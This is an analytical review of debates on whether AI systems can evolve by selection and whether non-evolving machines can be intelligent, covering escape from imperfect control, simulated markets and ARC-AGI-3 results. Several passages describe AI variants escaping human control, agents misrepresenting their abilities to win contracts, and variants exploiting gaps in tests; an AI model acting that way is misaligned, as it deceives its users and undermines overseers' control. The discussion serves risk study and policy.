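*Robot Evolution* similarly argues that robots with the intelligence of animals could do significant harm, especially if they cooperated as ants and wasps do. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues that computers can never threaten humanity's existence unless they can replicate without human help. That seems too strong, since a machine in charge of nuclear weapons could threaten humanity's existence without replicating.

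### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. The variants that get copied most then become common, whether or not they are useful to anyone.

Programs can evolve harmful behavior with very little intelligence. In Tierra, a simulation from around 1990, programs competed for memory and processing time, and the first was only 80 instructions long. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* reports that such simulations have produced parasites, parasites of parasites, and deception. But Tierra's programs ran in a sealed environment, so they could harm only one another.

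The *PNAS* paper treats the breeder scenario as risky too. Farmers have bred animals for traits such as milk or fur, which don't affect whether people can control them. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, and human control depends on people having more of that ability than the AI. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. Chess programs are weak evidence about AI agents, because they can only choose moves on a board.

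The HUN-REN Centre gives the same two reasons as Farmer and Belin for thinking that AI could evolve faster than living things. In Lo and Zhao's model, however, these advantages help only if learning or search is effective enough.

### Control that is almost complete

Another risk, according to the paper, is that any imperfect control over reproduction will favour variants that can escape it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose that 10,000 copies of a program each make ten new copies and then stop running. A control deletes 99% of the new copies, but one of the original 10,000 differs slightly, so the control deletes only half of its descendants.

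| Generation | Ordinary copies | Escaping copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,999 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 5 | 1,005 |
| 2 | 100 | 25 | 125 |
| 3 | 10 | 125 | 135 |
| 4 | 1 | 625 | 626 |

The control appears to be working for two generations. By the fourth, nearly every copy can escape it and the population is growing fivefold per generation.

However, imperfect control can still work if it shrinks the population before a way of escaping arises. Without that one unusual copy, the population would probably have died out after about five generations, even though the control let 1% of copies through. Doctors suppress HIV on the same principle, by combining drugs so that the virus would need several rare mutations at once to escape them.

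Boudry agrees that self-replicating AI would be very hard to eliminate once it was loose. He expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a catastrophe. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. But most computer viruses copy themselves without any mutation, as Boudry noted in an earlier paper with the philosopher Simon Friederich, so they are a poor guide to software that evolves. Parasites can also be very dangerous without wiping out their hosts, as when the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people.

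### Darwinian spaces and domestication

That earlier paper, *The Selfish Machine?*, was a reply to Hendrycks. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions, but argue that much less follows from this than Hendrycks thinks. They rely on Godfrey-Smith's idea of Darwinian spaces, in which a population can be more or less Darwinian.

Each axis of a Darwinian space measures one feature of a population, such as how accurately its members are copied, or how far their success depends on their own traits rather than on luck. A population is a point in this space. Wild rabbits lie close to the corner that holds the textbook cases of natural selection. Empires are a marginal case, because some grow faster than others but they don't clearly have offspring. Boudry and Friederich place today's AI a long way from the rabbits:

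| Feature | Wild rabbits | AI models today |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Undirected mutation and mixing of genes | Mostly training and deliberate redesign |
| Size of changes | Usually small | Sometimes a complete replacement |
| Inheritance | From two parents | From many sources, including rival products |
| What decides which variants multiply | Survival and mating | Choices by developers and customers |

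The last row matters most. Dog breeders have never controlled which mutations arise, but they have produced many docile and obedient breeds by choosing the parents. Dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions as fully as the evolution of wolves does. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of using a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then drawing a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses the winners. The criticism seems right, because breeding and blind selection favour very different traits, even though they may be the same process in theory.

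Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. A domesticated population can still be dangerous, since people breed fighting dogs and could select AI for use as weapons. Products can become safer even when companies compete, as aircraft did because passengers and regulators demanded it. They concede that AI can fail in more ways than an aircraft and that its makers understand it less well. Controlled breeding can go wrong when breeders don't understand what they are changing, as when people who knew nothing of genes bred poisonous potatoes.

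Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that nobody is in charge of openly published models. Even if the original developer selects for docility, later users may select for virality or for the ability to attack other systems. Boudry answers that selection by many people with different tastes is still breeding, as it was with medieval crops. He compares AI that people have selected to hold users' attention to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive. He thus defends the distinction between breeding and blind selection, but in effect he also concedes much of the danger, because cigarettes kill millions of people a year.

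### Rare failures and precaution

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that breeding can go wrong even under human control. People can judge a very complex system only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose a model does something disastrous in one session out of 100,000. A test of 10,000 sessions would miss the problem about 90% of the time, but a model used for a million sessions a day would fail this way about ten times daily.

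Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders didn't understand what they were selecting either. That is true, but a fault in a model is present in every copy, while a vicious dog can bite only the people near it.

The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues think it gives AI systems leverage over people, which could help them gain the ability to replicate with heritable variation. Boudry replies that deception in nature serves the deceiver's genes, while a language model in use gains nothing by it, because its success at deceiving people doesn't affect whether it has descendants. Whether Boudry's argument holds depends on how people choose which models and prompts to keep.

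Finally, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle. They argue that because some experts think society could collapse, governments should regulate now instead of waiting for certainty. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm, and blames opposition to nuclear power for many deaths from air pollution. But he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. Such a ban would probably block few useful products, since few need to copy themselves without supervision. The two sides still disagree, mostly about how close the danger is and how much further regulation should go.

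### Evolution in a simulated market

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues tested some of these arguments experimentally in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (October 2026). Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents used the same frozen language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task.

1. In each round, every agent got the same arithmetic problem, which combined two products of five-digit numbers.
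2. An agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.
3. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid one unit for each token that it wrote.
4. Agents with a negative balance went bankrupt and left the market. To replace each one, the language model rewrote the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

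As a control, the researchers ran a third condition without money, in which they removed two agents at random each round and picked the parents at random. They ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random removal | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

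The rise under random removal could be due to chance, or rewriting may tend to make prompts more thorough. The effect of selection is therefore best measured against random removal. By the last round, accuracy under selection was 27 percentage points higher than under random removal in one market and 57 points lower in the other.

The model is more accurate when it writes out its working. The token market charged for words, so it also removed the working, although nobody had selected for wrong answers. One surviving prompt began, "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the market's ten runs, every agent in the final round descended from a single founder.

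No agent knew the payment rule, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds, so the agents can't have planned the change. The model didn't change either, so a test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself would have given the same result before and after, even though the population built on it had become almost useless.

The experiment is closer to a breeder scenario than to an ecosystem, because the researchers' program did all the copying. It shows that domestication can produce an unwanted trait when that trait goes together with one the breeder rewards. The same thing happens in animal breeding, where chickens bred for fast growth often have leg problems.

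Pilgrim and colleagues say that the cheap, useless agents resemble the selfish ones that Hendrycks describes. The resemblance is slight, because these agents gained no power over anyone, and real customers who checked the answers would stop paying. The result is more worrying for work that customers can't easily check.

Pilgrim and colleagues also describe an experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts while rewriting their own instructions. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. Each agent revised itself rather than leaving descendants, so this was not natural selection. But the experiment weakens Boudry's argument about deception, because how well the agents deceived others could influence which instructions they kept.

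### Whether learning replaces selection

Selection might seem to matter less as machines get better at learning and redesign. Boudry and Friederich suggest that superintelligent AIs would plan their own development rather than leave it to a blind, clumsy process.

The opposing argument is that learning and redesign change where variants come from, but don't stop some variants from outnumbering others. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes every new AI model as adding to the variation that natural selection acts on. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, studies AIs that design their own descendants, and expects the traits of these AIs to depend on how successfully earlier AIs designed and spread their descendants.

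Suppose two kinds of program redesign themselves with equal foresight. The first concentrates on its task and grows in number by 50% each round, while the second concentrates on spreading and doubles each round. If they start out equally common, the second kind will outnumber the first by about 315 to 1 after 20 rounds, even though no change in either was random.

So foresight in each program doesn't guarantee foresight in the population. But this example assumes that versions differ in how fast they spread, that descendants inherit the difference, and that nobody limits the copying. Real systems meet these conditions to very different degrees:

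| System | Which versions persist | What descendants inherit | Who controls copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies of a frozen model, without notes | All or none | Nothing that they learned in use | The developer |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agents that run and can still edit code | The agent's code | The researchers' program |
| Openly published models | Those that people choose to adapt | Weights | Many separate people |
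| Tierra | Programs that compete best for memory and processing time | The program's code | The programs themselves |

In the first row, selection cannot act on what is learned because it is not inherited. The Darwin Gödel Machine does pass on its improvements. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see it as a step towards an ecosystem, but Boudry points out that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring. He is right about the current system, which would become an ecosystem only if its agents gained control of their own copying.

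A machine that controlled its own copying might still prevent harmful evolution. A critic of *deconfusing ai and evolution*, a forum post that argues that selection continues, asks why a fully autonomous AI couldn't design its hardware with enough redundancy to resist drift. Software can detect copying errors and reject altered copies, but a system that rejected every change could not learn anything lasting. To keep improving, it would have to accept some changes and test them, and an imperfect test would favour variants that exploit the test's gaps.

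### Assessing evolvability separately from capability

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to ask whether a system can become a lineage, as well as how capable it is. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that checks for five properties:

- The system can create new copies or instances of itself without human help.
- Prompts, memories, code or other parts persist and pass to later versions.
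- Something produces variation, such as rewriting or further training.
- Rewards, market success or another pressure favours some variants over others.
- The system can act on the outside world, for example through a browser or a robot.

Developers of high-impact agents would also have to record what each prompt, memory and merged model was derived from. Before a release, they would have to show that they could shut the system down and revoke each variant.

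The list would help because a test that measures only capability can miss most of these properties. The customer-service agent at the simulated bank kept and revised its own notes, but it could not copy itself. The simulated market had inheritance, variation and selection, but its agents could only submit answers, and the researchers' program did the copying. Neither would count as a self-sustaining lineage, though both had several of the necessary parts.

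Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but most of their criteria are yes-or-no questions. They don't specify how much variation would be too much or how many generations would be too many. An assessment could also go out of date. If Müller and colleagues are right that more capable systems may gain the ability to replicate, developers would have to repeat the assessment whenever a system became more capable or gained new access.

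## How to judge the intelligence of a machine that does not evolve

A test of capability can overlook a lineage that evolves. Conversely, some philosophers and scientists deny that machines are intelligent on the grounds that they do not evolve, or do not adapt as living things do. An individual person can be intelligent without being able to evolve, so anyone who argues this has to explain why machines should be different.

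### Survival needs as a measure

The philosopher Oisin Deery, in *Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines*, offers such an explanation:

1. A natural species' survival needs shape its intelligence more than anything else does, and they are also the right measure of it.
2. Evolution does not shape artificial systems, so their makers would have to supply an equivalent.
3. Nobody currently knows how to do that.
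4. Therefore, nobody can currently build a system that is intelligent in anything like the way members of a natural species are.

The first premise claims that survival needs both shape intelligence and measure it. The first claim is broadly right for animals. The second is a useful reason not to test apes on spelling, but it works badly when solving a problem doesn't help survival. A mathematician who skips meals to finish a proof is neglecting a survival need, but that doesn't show a lack of intelligence. Deery could reply that survival needs are a measure only for natural species. But then the measure wouldn't apply to machines, so it couldn't show that a machine lacks intelligence.

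The second premise is mostly true, although evolution strategies can train language models. But it is unclear why a system's origin should matter once the system exists. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical copy of himself. Davidson thought the copy's words would mean nothing, because it had never encountered the things they name. History may matter for meaning, but a system's current abilities depend on how it is built now, so the copy could mend a bicycle as well as Davidson could.

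The third premise depends on what counts as an equivalent. Training on human text supplies at least part of what evolution and culture gave to people.

Deery also doesn't deny that machines are intelligent, and concludes only that their intelligence would be unlike ours. Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability in some areas with errors that few people would make. In their view, neither a silly mistake nor a high IQ score settles whether a system has general intelligence.

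According to The Next Web's *AI must have its own goals to be truly intelligent* (2021), the neuroscientist Daeyeol Lee defines intelligence as the ability of life to solve complex problems "for its self-replication". This excludes machines by definition, whatever they can do. It also fits some people poorly, since a celibate Shaker who designs a better broom does nothing for self-replication. Lee adds that a truly intelligent AI would need its own goals, but that seems to be a requirement for autonomy rather than intelligence. An accountant who spends all day on clients' problems still needs intelligence to solve them.

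### Uses that nobody can list

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argue in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022) that no algorithm can be generally intelligent. Their argument rests on affordances, the things an object allows an agent to do. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint or wedge a door. They hold that the number of its uses is indefinite, and that no rule puts them in an order a program could work through. In their view, organisms find new uses because staying alive gives them goals, while an algorithm has only the categories its programmer gave it.

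Kauffman's favourite example of unpredictability in evolution is the swim bladder, which lets a fish control its depth and probably evolved from the lungs of earlier fish. Nobody who studied those lungs could have listed all their future uses.

The premise that the uses of a screwdriver can't be listed does limited damage to the case for machine intelligence. A program can print every possible sentence in order of length, so it would eventually describe every use that can be put into words. The hard part is recognising which sentences describe useful ones. People can't list all the uses either, but they notice one when they need it. Experiments will have to determine whether a machine can do the same.

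The premise about fixed categories is true of many older programs but doubtful for neural networks, which form categories in training, and for agents that write new programs as they work. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the foundation that Chollet co-founded, partly tests this. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that an agent gets a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells, seven numbered actions and a reset. It gets no instructions, goal or explanation of the colours. Its only feedback is a score that rises when it clears a level.

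GPT-6 Astra found the rules and goals of nearly all these games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it invented a compact notation for objects and plans. In a version of the test where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added combat rules and a model of moving guards, all without being given a list of these objects or tools.

This is good evidence that an algorithm can discover affordances, but not that it is capable of open-ended invention, because the games have fixed rules and goals, as ARC Prize acknowledges. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the foundation is developing a successor for early 2027 that requires new ideas.

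Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman may be right that evolution is open-ended in a way that today's machines are not. But lungs evolved into swim bladders over many generations, and no individual fish worked out that a lung could control its depth. The swim bladder is therefore evidence about a lineage, not about the intelligence of any fish.

### The objection from frozen weights

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews scientists for a podcast, made a more practical objection in a 2025 essay. He imagined teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once and then giving the next student written notes on the mistakes. No notes would be good enough. Patel argued that a human employee becomes more useful over six months by building up context and learning from small failures, while a language model starts afresh each time, like each new saxophone student. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning,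 argued in an interview with Patel later that year that an intelligent system should keep learning from the consequences of its own actions, as animals do.

In *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, Erden (2025) considers "in-context learning" a misnomer if learning means a permanent update of the system.

This objection concerns learning, not evolution. A model that updated its weights every evening from the day's work would satisfy Patel and perhaps Sutton, but it would have no evolvability if nobody ever copied it. Conversely, in the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues, the population of prompts evolved although none of the agents learned anything.

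Defenders of frozen models have three replies:

- **In-context learning.** The improvement within a session is real, but it ends with the session.
- **Written memory.** Notes outlast the session, but they help only if the software finds the right one and the model can use it.
- **Retraining.** The developer can train the next version on what went wrong with the last. This changes the weights, but it takes months, and a customer's private data may never reach the developer.

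The replies are about different things. In-context learning is an ability of the model, written memory belongs to an agent built around the model, and retraining improves a developer's series of models. The claim that "GPT-6 can't learn on the job" could be true of the model but false of the agent and the series, or the reverse.

### How one model can score 13% or 95%

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the distinction between a model and an agent matters. Its score compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with the median for people who completed that level. To score 100%, an agent must clear every level at least as efficiently as that median, which is a demanding standard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

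In July 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the official test. OpenAI noticed that the test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew long, so the model had to keep working out each game again. OpenAI turned on one setting that keeps the reasoning and another that summarises old history instead of deleting it. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, software that goes further by having the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against past moves and use it to plan.

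| Set-up for GPT-5.6 Sol, 25 public games | What the agent keeps during a game | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Official test | Recent moves and brief notes | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's two settings | Its reasoning and a summary of older history | 38.3% |
| Schema | A tested program of the game's rules | 95.35% |

The weights were the same in all three rows. The last score is somewhat inflated because Zeng and colleagues reran the games that went badly, using more reasoning the second time, and kept the better result.

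Part of an agent's score may also come from the people who wrote its software. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes a "Human Intelligence Harness", which scored 95.3% after the foundation built as much human knowledge into it as it could. According to The Decoder, Chollet's rule for official tests forbids software made for the benchmark but allows general settings open to every customer. That seems sensible, since memory that works for any task is part of the product but knowledge of the test is not.

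With such settings, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September on games that developers could not see in advance. In one run, it needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. When it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, it scored 62.7%. Faisal reports a similar gap for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% with the first setup and 70.3% with notes alone. So Astra learns new games at least as efficiently as people, provided it retains its earlier reasoning.

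Smaller models can do well too. The agents in Frieder (2026), *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, scored 75.56% on one graphics processor in nine hours, without training any weights on the test games. They kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts.

Remembering can also mislead a learner. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent*, an agent cleared the first level of a game on the theory that it could push boxes, then failed the second by relying on the same theory. A learner has to work out which lessons from one level apply to the whole game.

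### Learning over a long deployment

A game lasts only hours, so it doesn't test Patel's objection, which is about months. Hendrycks and colleagues measured lasting memory directly in 2025. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero out of a possible 10 percentage points for storing new long-term memories, although GPT-5's total score was 57%, up from GPT-4's 27% two years earlier.

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) presents a test that treats notes and weight changes alike. Its puzzles come from the first ARC-AGI benchmark, and each has a hidden rule for turning one grid into another.

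1. The learner meets 200 puzzles based on 25 rules. Each rule comes back eight times, often after a long gap and always with a new grid.
2. Every wrong answer costs one point, and so does every worked example that the learner asks for. Failing a puzzle costs 16.
3. Afterwards, the researchers freeze the learner and give it new puzzles based on the same rules, then 100 puzzles based on rules it has never met.
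4. They compare its costs with those of the same learner when they wipe its memory before each puzzle. If wiping raises the average cost from 8 points to 10, memory has saved 20%.

The table gives some of the results for two fairly small models, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.3 Flash.

| Model and what it keeps | Saved on familiar rules | Saved on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, the worked examples only | 37% | −1% |
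| Qwen, a program for each rule | 65% | 3% |
| Qwen, updated weights | 57% | 29% |
| GLM, its own notes | 12% | 0% |
| GLM, notes with expert guidance | 74% | 7% |

Only the weight updates clearly helped with new rules. The other figures in the last column are too close to zero to show an effect. Notes and programs helped the models remember, but didn't make them better at solving puzzles in general. These results support Patel's saxophone comparison.

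However, the comparison isn't entirely even, because Qwen's weights were trained to imitate GLM, which had expert guidance. Lenton and colleagues tried to allow for this by having GLM write Qwen's notes as well, but those notes still saved little or nothing on new rules. Stronger models might make better use of notes.

Notes help more when the new tasks share something with the old ones. In *FINDER* (2026), written lessons raised the accuracy of four frozen models on research questions by 3.7 to 19.2 percentage points. Much of what the agents had to learn was how their search tool behaved, and the tool stayed the same across questions. The method needs correct answers to a set of practice questions, which many real jobs lack.

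A frozen model with notes can therefore learn the particulars of a workplace, such as its tools and policies, as the agent at the simulated bank did. The evidence that it can gain general skill this way is much weaker.

### The open problems that AI solved in 2026

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old problem about covering a network with loops so that every link belongs to exactly two of them. According to Faisal, OpenAI's agents also proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers.

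Neither OpenAI nor Faisal says whether any weights changed during this work. They were probably frozen, because models of this kind normally run that way. Live Science reported that the Navier–Stokes proof took about 10,000 agents 88 hours, which is too short for a new large training run. It is long enough for smaller updates, though, and a model's weights have changed during a proof attempt before. When Google DeepMind's AlphaProof worked on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it generated variations of each problem and trained on them during the attempt.

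If the weights stayed frozen, these proofs refute the claim that a system must change its weights to solve very hard, unfamiliar problems. If the weights changed, the proofs would lend some support to Sutton's emphasis on learning, but they still wouldn't show that the models had evolved.

The proofs are a weaker reply to Patel because a conjecture has an exact statement, and anyone with the right software can check a formal proof of it. An employee has to learn what a particular manager means by "a good summary", which nobody has written down.

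### Adaptation during deployment as a new axis

Developers already use more computing power to train AI models and to let them think longer before answering. In *Position*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that AI progress needs a third axis, "evolution", in which developers also use computing power to improve a system after its release. They predict that the more computing power developers use for this, the better the system will adapt.

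Lin and colleagues give the example of an agent that computes statistics from a company's server logs. An update renames a field in the logs, and the agent starts failing. Retraining the model would be expensive and might damage other abilities. If the agent only saved a note about the failure, it would have to solve the problem again each time. They propose a separate "evolver" agent that finds the cause, writes a new tool for reading the logs, and installs it only if it passes tests.

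Writing a tool saves money when a problem keeps coming back. If reasoning through the new format costs $2 each time, and a tool costs $60 to write and test plus 5 cents per use, the tool pays for itself after 31 uses.

The word "evolution" is misleading here because a single system revises itself, and no variants compete to leave descendants. The proposal combines learning with redesign, so it depends on the quality of the tests, like every system that keeps changes an evaluator approves.

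A new axis would also need to produce gains that keep growing as it is given more computing power. The evidence for this is thin. Lenton and colleagues found that weight updates generalised better when one system learned from several users at once, which fits the prediction, but the rewrites of AIDE² became less frequent as the run went on. Four of the researchers behind the proposal also contributed to an "evolved" agent on the ARC Prize community leaderboard. It scored 12.3% at a cost of $5,300. Another agent with the same date, which only collected confirmed knowledge in one file, scored 43.9% for $1,406. The two may have used different models, so this is only weak evidence that elaborate adaptation isn't always better.

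Lin and colleagues also claim that training before release can't keep up with a changing world. This is convincing for a company's private log format, which no future model will have seen, but less so for general skill, where new versions have improved very quickly.

In *Tycho* (2026), which describes another ARC-AGI-3 agent, the agent may learn about the game during a run, but the software around it changes only between runs. This precaution makes it possible to tell whether a score rose because the agent learned the task or because its makers improved the agent.

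### Borrowing from developmental biology

Erden wants to change how the weights themselves learn. The complaint is that a neural network destroys old knowledge when it learns something new. A network with two weights is enough to show the problem:

- The first task requires the weights to add up to 2, and training has set both to 1.
- The second task requires the first weight to be 3. Gradient descent raises it from 1 to 3 and leaves the other alone, because the second task doesn't depend on it.
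- The weights now add up to 4, so the network fails the first task.

Setting the weights to 3 and −1 would satisfy both tasks, and training on both at once would find such a solution. The network had enough capacity for both, but training on the second task included no signal to preserve what it had learned from the first. Developers can mix old examples into the new training, but Erden objects that the store of examples would keep growing for as long as the system learned.

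Erden and Faltings compare this with the history of evolutionary theory. For much of the twentieth century, biologists described evolution mainly as a gradual shift in gene frequencies and paid little attention to how bodies develop. Later work showed that evolution often keeps old processes intact and changes when and where they switch on, as when a single gene triggers a whole eye on a fly's wing. Erden and Faltings recommend three similar principles for AI:

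1. A system should store what it learns in self-contained parts with simple connections between them.
2. It should reuse those parts through higher-level controls, without altering their insides.
3. It should grow new parts where it needs them, try out variants there, and leave the rest alone.

The diagnosis is good, but Erden goes too far in calling current methods completely incapable of integrating new knowledge. In *Continual-ARC*, weight updates over a long series of tasks improved performance on both old and new rules. The updates changed only a small set of added weights and left the original ones fixed, which is a modest version of the third principle. Erden and Faltings cite early systems built on their principles, but concede that some have had problems with size. Nobody has yet shown that the approach can compete with large neural networks.

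They also don't claim that an AI has to evolve. They explicitly reject the idea that it needs a genome, and want to use principles from evolved organisms inside a single learning system. They are therefore proposing a way to improve learning, which gives no reason to deny intelligence to machines that have no descendants.

### Three scores for GPT-6 Astra

A machine can be strong in one of these abilities and weak in another, so it makes sense to score them separately. GPT-6 Astra is a good example because several organisations have tested it.

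| Score | Main evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Present problem solving | 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath | Very high on well-defined problems |
| Learning during use | 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 when it keeps its reasoning, 62.7% with only its notes | Very high within a task, none afterwards without outside memory |
| Evolvability of its lineage | Large gains between versions, by unknown means | Unknown, and under OpenAI's control |

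**Present problem solving.** ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 95.0% for the GPT-6 family on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles, and this supports the mathematics result. Both tests have definite right answers. If Astra's intelligence is strange in Chilson and Schwitzgebel's sense, these scores are poor predictors of how well it would settle a dispute between colleagues, for example. A fair assessment would list results by type of task instead of averaging them.

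**Learning during use.** The two ARC-AGI-3 scores come from two agents with the same weights, so a report should always state what the agent could keep. Over longer periods, the bare model scores zero. An agent that gives Astra a permanent memory would score higher, but we don't know by how much. The test by Lenton and colleagues could measure this, and its most informative result would be the saving on rules the agent had never seen.

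**Evolvability of the lineage.** OpenAI's models improved very quickly in 2026, assuming that the standard ARC-AGI-3 test stayed much the same. On that test, GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% in July, GPT-6 scored 62.7% in September, and GPT-6.2 scored 70.3% in November. ARC Prize also lists 99.95% for GPT-6, but that score reflects better memory settings as well as a better model.

But fast improvement isn't the same as evolvability, because redesign or longer training could have produced it without any selection. To score evolvability, an assessor would need to know what each version inherits from the one before, how many variants OpenAI tries, and how often a variant beats its parent. Gan and Isola's experiments suggest that random changes to a model as large as Astra would often be useful, but only OpenAI can make them because it doesn't publish the weights.

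Frieder used a version of Alibaba's Qwen, a model with published weights. He removed parts of it, compressed the rest and trained some of the weights further on records of the agent's own work. According to Faisal, all the winning entries in the 2026 ARC Prize competition are open source, so others can copy and modify them. Qwen is less capable than Astra, but far more people can make new versions of it.
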